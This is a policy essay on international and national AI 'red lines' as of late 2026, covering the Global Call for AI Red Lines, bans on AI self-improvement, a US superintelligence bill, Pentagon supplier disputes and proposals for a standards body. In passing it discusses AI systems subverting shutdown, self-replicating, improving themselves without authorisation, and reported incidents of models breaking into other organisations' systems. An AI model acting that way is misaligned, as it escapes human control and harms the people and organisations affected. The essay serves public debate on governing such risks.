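The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, so their signatures do not bind their employers. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

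The Call is only a few paragraphs long. It describes dangers, such as engineered pandemics and the loss of human control, but contains no specific prohibition. The organisers give ten examples in a separate set of questions and answers, and add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any particular one:

- **Uses:** AI control of nuclear launches; weapons that kill without meaningful human control; mass surveillance and social scoring; AI that poses as a human; AI-generated child abuse material and hidden manipulation of minors; and persuasion beyond the level of human experts, used to manipulate large populations.
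- **Behaviours:** uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure; help with weapons of mass destruction; self-replication or significant self-improvement without human authorisation; and systems that nobody can shut down immediately after losing control of them.

Some of the proposed red lines already have official support. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance.

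The organisers want any treaty to combine a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee how countries carry it out. They chose the end of 2026 as the deadline because they expected governments to have less room to act as AI improved. They cite a 2024 Google DeepMind study in which the median forecast for AI that can copy itself and spread across the internet was 2027.

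The deadline was always optimistic. The signatories asked for an agreement to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. But under the organisers' own plan, governments would only have opened the way to treaty negotiations by then, through either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In the campaign's first six months, its organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six areas of risk, including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, came up independently at each one. This consistency is encouraging, but the campaign ran the workshops itself, and they probably attracted people who already favoured red lines.

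On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement with 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
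- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The last request comes closest to a red line, but a meeting is a mild consequence for crossing one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The absence of the United States and China matters most because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models.

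Two days later, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei proposed starting with "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. States already ban these weapons under a convention from the 1970s, so such an agreement would be easy for them to accept, but it would add little unless it required developers to prevent this use of their models.

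The American position left little room for even a narrow treaty. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. His adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that international bodies should share best practices and not set up a global regulatory scheme. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes both men. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). His call was too general to commit China to any limit.

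After Trump and Xi met that week, the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The channel could help after an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds.

Britain, France and Japan signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or xAI. The developers promised fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models, including during training and internal use. The promise resembles the Global Call's example about shutdown, but it covers only operations "within their control", which excludes a model that has copied itself to someone else's server. The published versions differ on verification,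 the Global Call's second pillar. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the most urgent tasks, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not.

With less than four weeks to the deadline, there was no sign of the General Assembly resolution or the ministerial statement that the organisers had planned for. Governments had agreed to start developing rules on only one of the ten examples, autonomous weapons.

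### A call for lines that names none

Critics objected that calling for red lines without naming any is asking for very little. One compared it to calling for good AI governance by the end of 2026, which nobody opposes. To show that the appeal's examples did not help, the same critic invented bad red lines in the same style, such as a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population. The real examples can be just as hard to apply. A ban on systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction might already cover the models that OpenAI rates High in biology because they could help novices.

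Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA and is a lead organiser of the Call, replied that governments have to choose the lines through negotiation. He thought including a specific line would probably have caused the project to fail. Even the core team was unsure of the wording, and he believed some versions would have done more harm than good.

Segerie also suggested that governments start by harmonising the thresholds in companies' existing policies, for example those for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold partly depends on whether AI can produce a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Anthropic's highest threshold in 2025 was two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic measured progress in effective training compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware. It estimated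 that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress meant 1,225-fold growth (35²), which it rounded to 1,000.

If AI progressed three times as fast as in both companies' baselines, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. To set a common threshold, governments would have to choose a figure between twofold and fivefold, and decide whether to measure compute or time.

Segerie accepts that any such figure would be arbitrary. He compares it with the nuclear industry's limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years. Regulators could have added or removed a zero, he argues, but they benefit from having a limit. He would leave the technical details to an expert body that could update them without changing the treaty. This answers the complaint about vagueness well, since few treaties contain test procedures, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that the Call asked for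 little, because people who want a twofold limit and people who would accept a fiftyfold one could both sign the Call.

### Drafting a ban on AI that improves itself

Self-improvement is a good test of whether negotiators could turn an example into a rule. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants at a December 2025 workshop held after the Call noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit would be contentious. The table compares four possible wordings.

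| Wording | Source | Harmless systems it might catch | Dangers it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Beijing statement | A model that corrects its own notes between tasks | A laboratory where staff approve every change without reading it |
| No ability to improve itself "significantly" without human authorisation | Global Call | A model that could do so but never has | Many small improvements that add up |
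| No updating of its own weights in real time | The Future Society's workshop | A translation tool that learns from corrections | A model that designs and trains its successor |
| No generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | Adapted from OpenAI's threshold | A speed-up that came mainly from new hardware | Anything slower than fivefold |

The first two wordings depend on human approval, which can be superficial. An engineer who approves 500 changes proposed by an AI system to its own training code in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. The workshop's participants expected companies and governments to claim that such oversight was enough, arguing that national security required them to win the race with China.

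The fourth wording avoids this problem because it measures results, but confirming a breach takes longer. If progress has to run at five times the 2024 pace for three months before anyone can confirm a breach, AI will have advanced as far as it would have in 15 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI has a second trigger that would come earlier, a "superhuman research scientist agent", but it is much harder to test for.

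AI researchers disagree about whether red lines on automating AI research would work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

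Even supporters of red lines worried that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. Anyone can check a benchmark score, but a model might reach the score without being able to improve itself, or the reverse. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody knows how to measure it. One company researcher also called verification "a nightmare". Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep such models for internal use, where a rule that applied only at release would not cover them.

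The study is useful for its arguments but a poor guide to how many researchers hold each view. Only 14% of the 182 people invited took part, and the team recruited partly through personal contacts and among people who had published on self-improvement. Field and colleagues also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", so a participant could have supported a red line without wanting a ban.

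### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026, the day of the Security Council meeting, that would write a ban on superintelligence into criminal law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

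Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could be forcibly dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

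The bill covers both superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits, meaning dangerous abilities that might lead to it. The sponsors' examples include subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. In a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar adds developing biochemical weapons and "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

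The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The sponsors' own evidence supports this, because it describes existing models that have already shown one of the listed abilities. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders' office justified the bill by citing incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got into other organisations' systems.

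The main definition may cover current models too. They match skilled people at programming, mathematics, translation and many other tasks, which is arguably "a broad range". The press release describes a narrower ban, on AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Congress's choice between these phrases could determine whether a company's existing product is legal.

Sanders might not see this as a defect, since he wants to stop development now. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after changing it. But hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and a developer may be unable to remove a model's hacking ability without making it worse at programming. Vague wording in a criminal law is also risky, because US courts can strike down a statute that does not give people fair warning of what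 it forbids.

According to Reason, Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), is a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would avoid the argument about what counts as superintelligence, but Congress would still have to choose among wordings like those in the table.

### Who would enforce an international line

The Beijing scientists and the Call's organisers propose similar enforcement. The scientists want national governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so that officials know what companies are building and can stop dangerous models from spreading. The Call's organisers would add licences, mandatory audits and severe penalties. Some participants in The Future Society's workshop also wanted cloud companies to log large AI workloads, which would help regulators find unregistered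 developers.

The scientists' second proposal is to make access to global markets conditional on an international audit of each country's regulations, not of each model. The United States already does something similar in aviation. It checks whether another country's regulator meets international safety standards. If the regulator doesn't, the United States stops that country's airlines from opening new routes to America.

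Countries can use market access to influence a company that earns, say, 30% of its revenue from them, but this gives them no influence over a model that the company uses only internally, and little over one whose weights anyone can download. Enforcement would also hurt the countries doing it. If neither the United States nor China met the standard, the 20 countries that signed the September statement would have to give up most of the best models.

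The third proposal is an international body to verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the same comparison when he launched the September statement, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The Call's organisers cite earlier weapons treaties as proof that rivals can cooperate, but these treaties had different results. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. This contrast is a strong argument for the Call's second pillar, verification.

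AI would be harder to inspect than uranium, because someone can steal or secretly copy a model and leave the original in place, while diverted uranium leaves a gap in the accounts. Inspectors could more easily monitor the large data centres used to train the most capable models, as the Indian Express article suggests, but they would need the host countries' permission. The workshop's participants considered coordination between the United States and China a precondition for any universal red line on loss of control.

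Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, thinks governments should not wait for a treaty. He argues that they have lost control of the companies, not the technology, and that negotiations would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his comments). His argument is persuasive for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, over which California is already suing OpenAI, but less so for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because few countries have a law against releasing such a model.

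## Do red lines need joint and public standards?

The nine cases differ in who drew the line, who judges it and what a breach costs.

| Case | Who set the line | Operational test | Who judges | Sanction | Public? | Joint? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | EU legislators | Conditions in the Act and guidelines | National authorities, the AI Office, courts | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Yes | Yes, 27 countries | No widely known fine |
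| Company frameworks | Each developer | Evaluations that change with each model, plus executives' judgement | The developer | A delay the developer imposes on itself | Thresholds yes, most cut-offs no | No | OpenAI held back one model and released another that it rated Critical |
| State disclosure laws | Each developer, as the law requires | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Attorneys general, courts | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Frameworks yes, incident reports no | No | One public complaint, no known penalty |
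| Anthropic's military contract | Anthropic | None that Anthropic could run | The Pentagon, in practice | None that Anthropic could apply technically | Limits yes, military use no | No | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and two courts disagreed about it |
| June 2026 export order | Commerce Department | None published | Commerce secretary | Licence requirement, backed by civil and criminal penalties | No | No | Two models went offline, and the controls ended after 18 days |
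| Executive Order 14409 | US security agencies | Classified hacking benchmark | NSA director | None on paper | Order yes, threshold no | No | No published review |
| White House accord | Six companies | Each company's own standards, due in January | Company auditors and boards | None | Yes | Yes | Companies must hire auditors by 31 December |
| Autonomous weapons and nuclear command | Governments | "Human control", with no agreed definition | Each government | None | Yes | Yes | Nobody can verify the nuclear principle, and weapons talks run to 2028 |
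| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Campaigners | None | Nobody yet | None | Yes | Yes, but without governments | No agreement, weeks before the deadline |

Red lines can hold without being stated jointly and in public. In three of these cases, an outside authority could act against a company that crossed the line: the EU's bans, the state laws and the export order. As far as outsiders know, only the Commerce Department has done so, and its line was neither public nor joint. OpenAI also acted alone, using an unpublished standard, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The accord, the nuclear principle and the Global Call are joint and public, but none carries a penalty.

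The EU's bans are joint, public and backed by the threat of large fines, but their effect is hard to measure. The absence of fines could mean that companies stopped the banned practices or that regulators have been slow to look for them.

The cases better support a narrower claim, that joint and public standards should matter most in disputes like those with security agencies, where whoever wants to cross the line can also replace or punish whoever objects. When someone enforced a limit, either a government stopped a company or a company stopped itself. Nobody enforced an AI limit against a security agency. The EU exempts national security, California's law gives way to federal contracts, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

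### Holding a line alone

A supplier that refuses a powerful customer may lose the business to a competitor, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, and the customer still gets what it wanted. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concluded that if one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argued for a joint refusal before the Pentagon's deadline. Only a few companies build frontier models, and Claude was then the only one working inside the military's classified systems, so suppliers had leverage if they acted together. If they undercut Anthropic instead, every large customer would learn that safety limits are negotiable. However, xAI had reportedly signed that week, which already weakened the plan.

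Employees of OpenAI and Google tried to bring about a joint refusal. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026), and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon that night. *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the deal's restrictions reflected existing law and Pentagon policy and were not meant to create new legal standards. Anthropic wanted its limits because it thought existing law was inadequate. The two companies used much the same words for different rules,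 which allowed the Pentagon to accept OpenAI's and blacklist Anthropic, which held to its own.

Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic vs. the U.S. “Department of War”* (2026) argues that if each supplier negotiates its own limits, a government can choose the least restrictive supplier. The Forum, a policy group, proposes that democratic governments put the same clauses into every defence AI contract, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, compulsory logs, and formal approval for any wider use. Unlike the proposal in Just Security, this one would not have suppliers write the shared limits.

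### Lines that outsiders cannot read

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its rules for military use. She writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that such rules are vague and change often, which lets a company's leaders keep their options open. OpenAI had a ban on all military use when she joined in 2021. In 2024 it replaced the ban with wording she calls light on specifics.

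Shoker's best example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open models to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. In February 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the trial would have to comply with the company's usage policy. According to Shoker, whether this use complied depends on whether one counts the voice tool as part of the weapon or considers it separately. Even a journalist who watched the whole trial could not have told whether it crossed OpenAI's red line.

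The usage policy was public, so publication alone is not enough. People also need to be able to tell what would count as a breach.

Unpublished government lines have another drawback. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that when a review's standards are unknown and its rules obscure, passing it may depend as much on good relations with officials as on safety. They also describe "governance by streetlight", in which officials react to what they happen to learn and miss what developers conceal. A company that finds a dangerous biological ability in its next model might hesitate to tell the government if it cannot predict the response. With a published line, the company would at least know what it risked by reporting the finding.

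### What judges can measure officials against

Courts usually defer to officials on national security because officials know more about threats. In the California case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that it owed the government this deference but still ruled against it. Even the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the Pentagon, agreed that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, so the difficulty is deciding when courts should stop deferring.

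Two Supreme Court rulings differ in how closely the Court examined the government's reasons. In 2018 it upheld President Trump's travel ban after asking little more than whether the ban could plausibly serve security. A year later it rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the reason did not match the record and seemed contrived. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes to reconcile the rulings by making deference depend on the kind of decision officials have made. Under this proposal, if the Pentagon stops using Claude in a weapons system, judges should mostly leave that operational judgement alone. If it bars contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, judges should treat the ban as a punishment and check whether it fits the danger that the law addresses and whether the evidence supports the stated reason.

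This test is sensible, but it needs a law that describes a danger. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, on the same record, the Pentagon lost before Judge Lin under a law about an "adversary" and won in the D.C. Circuit under one about "any person". The wording of these laws, which Congress had chosen years earlier, did much to decide both cases.

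In 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Federal Communications Commission's limits on using Hikvision and Dahua cameras to protect "critical infrastructure". The court deferred to the government's view that the cameras were a risk. But the regulator's definition of critical infrastructure covered anything "connected to" 16 economic sectors or 55 listed functions, and the court rejected it as too broad and too hard to understand, according to Mondaq. The companies could win on the definition because the regulator had published it. Anyone challenging a classified threshold in the same way would first have to learn what it was.

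Publishing a standard does not guarantee that it is strict. Both supply chain laws are public, but they give officials wide powers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that the law Lin applied lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain systems without notice and with very limited court review. The other law requires notice, but the D.C. Circuit treated the Pentagon's failure to give it in advance as harmless.

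Neither court could address the question behind the dispute, whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or to choose whom to kill. Congress had written no rule on either use, so the judges had to decide the case under laws on purchasing, procedure and free speech.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

Some limits are easier to hold than others, whoever states them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked why the armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield, although their agreement was largely unspoken. A complete ban on gas needs no explanation. Armies could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer, but they would have raised questions about how much gas was allowed, where and when. If two enemies can barely communicate,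 each has to guess which limit the other will recognise, and the simplest one is the safest guess.

Schelling concluded that such limits must differ from the alternatives in kind, not only in degree. In the Korean War, both sides could see the difference between atomic weapons and all others, but no particular size of atomic bomb would have been an obvious place to stop. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces a similar passage from his later book *Arms and Influence*, in which he asks why an army that may use ten nuclear weapons may not use eleven, or twenty. He also thought that people respect an existing limit partly because they may not find another in time if someone breaks it.

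Most AI red lines are limits of degree. The table pairs four of them with simpler limits that would be harder to stretch.

| Limit of degree | A simpler limit | What the simpler limit would cost |
|---|---|---|
| No "mass" surveillance of Americans | No AI searches of Americans' personal data without a warrant | Slower searches for foreign spies and missing people |
| No lethal weapon without "meaningful" human control | A person approves every target | Drones that fail when jamming cuts the link, and slower defence against a swarm |
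| No "significant" help with biological weapons | No answers about a published list of pathogens | Less help for vaccine researchers |
| No "significant" self-improvement | No model may train another model | An end to routine work at every leading developer |

Schelling expected drawbacks like these, writing that the only limit two sides can agree on may be unfair to one of them or a nuisance to both. The limit in the last row is an extreme example, since no developer would accept it today. The surveillance limit looks more practical because judges already know how to decide whether police had a warrant.

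A number can also serve as a conspicuous limit if everyone already knows it. The 38th parallel was an arbitrary line across Korea, but it was already marked on maps. The EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations has some of this advantage over a less round number such as 1.7 × 10²⁵, though Dan Altman's research on land grabs suggests that a rival would still go slightly past an arbitrary line if the step looked trivial.

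Schelling's examples support joint and public limits less directly than they seem to. The armies in his examples settled on several limits without any joint statement. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned gas, but he argued that the ban alone did not explain why both sides refrained from using it. The Protocol gave them an agreement they could keep for fear of retaliation. One party can even supply a limit alone. If one of two separated parachutists has ever mentioned that he would head for the highest hill, the other knows where to look for him. Anthropic's two limits worked similarly in February, when OpenAI adopted almost the same wording.

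Two conditions were missing in February: visible violations and a shared interest in coordinating. Soldiers notice when the enemy uses gas, but Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude, and the public cannot see what happens on a classified network. Suppliers competing for the same contract also have less reason to coordinate than parachutists trying to find each other.

### Two suppliers and one contract

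In a simple model of competition, a government offers two suppliers a contract without limits, and each must accept or refuse. Accepting has a baseline value of 0. A supplier that refuses alone loses a contract worth *L*. If both refuse, the limit holds, which is worth *V* to each, perhaps in reputation or in harm avoided.

| | The rival refuses | The rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | *V* | −*L* |
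| Accept | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival also refuses, then refusing is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *V*). If the contract is worth $200 million and the limit $50 million, the supplier needs to be more than 80% sure that its rival will also refuse. At 60%, refusing would lose it $50 million on average, and at 90% it would gain $25 million.

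The letter from OpenAI and Google staff makes sense in these terms. A supplier that thinks its rival will probably refuse may still accept if it is less than 80% confident. A public promise from both could raise each one's confidence above that level without changing what either wants.

More rivals make this harder. With three rivals who decide independently, the supplier needs to be about 93% sure that each will refuse to be roughly 80% sure that all three will (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). In February 2026, one of Anthropic's three main rivals, xAI, had already accepted. If xAI's model could fully replace Claude, no assurance from the other two would have been enough.

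If the government imposes a penalty *P* on every supplier that refuses, the required confidence rises to (*L* + *P*)/(*L* + *V*). A penalty of 25 raises it from 80% to 90%. A penalty of 50 raises it to 100%, so even two suppliers who trust each other completely gain nothing by refusing together. The same is true whenever *P* is at least *V*, whatever the size of the contract. According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Few companies would value a limit that highly.

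A joint promise therefore protects suppliers from being replaced, but not from being punished. For protection from punishment, they need courts that will strike down the penalty or a law that prevents it. A statute banning the use in question would remove the problem, because *L* would fall to zero for every supplier.

The model leaves out two factors, one that makes joint refusal harder and one that makes it easier. First, a supplier that accepts while its rival refuses may win the rival's business. If that gain is worth 30, each supplier must be 91% confident that the other will refuse, without a penalty. If it is worth more than 50, each does better by breaking a joint promise even when it is certain that the other will keep it. Public promises would then fail unless suppliers lost something by breaking them. Second, a government can blacklist one supplier more easily than all of them,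 since it still needs someone's model. The threat of a penalty is therefore less credible against a united industry, although the Pentagon also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act.

### Gaming, early mistakes and weak members

Developers who know exactly where a threshold lies can aim just below it. To limit this problem, a government can publish the ability that triggers a review but keep the test tasks secret. Without a common standard, companies can game the system more easily by choosing their own tests. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but share no benchmark.

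Early limits may also be wrong. Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication after about a year, and changing a treaty would have taken much longer. A joint standard should therefore include a fast way to revise it. Some international bodies can change their standards quickly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's rules against money laundering, adopted new ones on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

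Waiting to set standards is also risky. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that officials cannot create standards and tests at the last minute, and that without them a crackdown may be the only tool available. Governments can more easily correct a limit that is too strict, which delays a useful model, than one that is too loose, which may let a developer publish weights that nobody can recall. This favours setting limits early for releases that cannot be undone, and waiting longer to limit models that a company can switch off.

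A group that decides by consensus tends to end up with the standard of its least demanding member. Imagine five developers that would tolerate 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 dangerous failures per 100,000 attempts. If each can veto anything stricter than its own preference, they will agree on 50. A majority vote could produce 5. Members can still set stricter standards for themselves, but a member under commercial pressure may cite the shared minimum as proof that it is doing enough.

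In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies already both measure the risks of their systems and decide how much risk society should accept, even without a joint standard. They compare this with early nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks people accept in daily life. But he believed that in a democracy engineers should only measure risks, and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that AI companies use a supposed race with China to justify weaker thresholds for military systems. If they are right, a joint standard written by the companies would have the same fault as their separate ones, because the companies would still be deciding how much risk is acceptable.

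Incumbents could also benefit. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, suspects that some calls for restraint come from market leaders protecting their position. An audit that costs $10 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Exempting small companies, as California's law partly does, helps, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. The concern about incumbents applies strongly to a plan that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, he wants an industry-funded standards body based in the US to vet models before they reach the American market.

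These objections are good reasons to keep companies from writing the common standard, but weaker reasons to have no common standard at all, because large developers already write their own standards and small developers have little influence over them.

### Secrecy and elected governments

Military planners have a particular reason to dislike published limits. An enemy that knows a drone cannot fire without a person's approval will jam the link to that person. Keeping the limit secret would protect the drone only until the enemy worked it out.

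But a secret limit gives the enemy no reason to observe it too. Schelling thought that countries kept to the Geneva Conventions in the Second World War largely because they wanted the same treatment in return, which worked because each side knew the rules. The case for secrecy is much weaker for surveillance at home, because the government answers to the people it is watching. A public law can govern secret operations. After a Senate committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. The act is public, though the court that approves surveillance under it usually meets in secret.

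Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but shares the Pentagon's objection to letting an unelected company set them. A new chief executive could drop the limits, and once Anthropic goes public, shareholders could drop them if they cost too much.

He also thinks private limits can prevent better ones. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have taken effect quietly, voters would have learned nothing about the administration's plans, and nobody would have pressed Congress to act. He considers a false sense of protection more dangerous than an obvious lack of it, and cites the 1978 act as a protection that came from public outrage.

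Gantt's argument is a serious problem for the joint refusal that Just Security proposed. If one supplier refuses, the government can hire another, but if they all refuse, a handful of executives whom the public cannot vote out have made defence policy. The suppliers would also risk an antitrust case. Limits that governments write for every supplier, as the Boston Global Forum proposes, would avoid both problems.

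His history is less convincing as a forecast. The dispute of February 2026 got enormous attention, but more than nine months later Congress had not banned either use, so exposure does not reliably lead to a law. In the meantime, a supplier that thinks its product is unsafe for some purpose should be able to decline that work, as it can with other customers, and the government should be able to buy elsewhere.

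### Trager's standards body

Trager (2026), a governance researcher at Oxford, offered the most developed plan for a joint and public standard in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He sees little chance that the United States and China will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes instead a new international organisation that would set safety standards and certify countries, modelled on the bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. It would not send inspectors into companies. It would work in four steps:

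- Governments found the body through a summit or ministerial declaration, then agree on standards. These might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to develop its successors only under strict supervision and if people can stop the process.
- Each member writes the standards into its own law.
- The body certifies countries that meet the standards and publicly lists those that don't.
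- Members stop trading AI technology with countries on the list.

The idea builds on Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), who suggested that a country might have to restrict both imports from uncertified countries and exports to them to earn its own certificate. In May, an essay in Fortune (2026) made a similar comparison with finance. It called nuclear arms control the wrong model because states ran nuclear weapons programmes at identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world.

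The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how such a list can work. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether countries' laws and regulators stop money laundering, and puts countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks must take extra care with customers in blacklisted countries and face huge fines for mistakes, so many of them leave those countries. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

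Export controls make Trager's plan stronger than a threat to close markets. A developer could keep a dangerous model for internal use without losing customers, but it would still need chips. Trager points out that the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan materials. The body would also collect data from companies that rent out computing power, which might reveal a large unannounced training run.

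In the two-supplier model, his plan would reduce what a supplier loses by refusing, because a company could not easily win business by moving to a country with looser rules. The standards would also be public, and every member would apply the same ones.

Checking them would be harder than Trager suggests. He argues that the body could read American laws and executive orders to confirm that the United States requires incident reports. This would show that a rule exists, but not that anyone enforces it. FATF also judges whether a country's rules work in practice, which takes visits and long assessments.

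A larger difficulty is that lists work best against countries that need the members more than the members need them. In 2016 FATF's assessors gave the United States their lowest grade for identifying who really owns companies, but it stayed off both lists. In AI the imbalance would be worse. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. If the United States and China stayed out, members would have about a tenth of the total. They would still control parts of the chip supply chain, but South Korea, Japan and Taiwan depend on American military protection and would be reluctant to cut off American companies.

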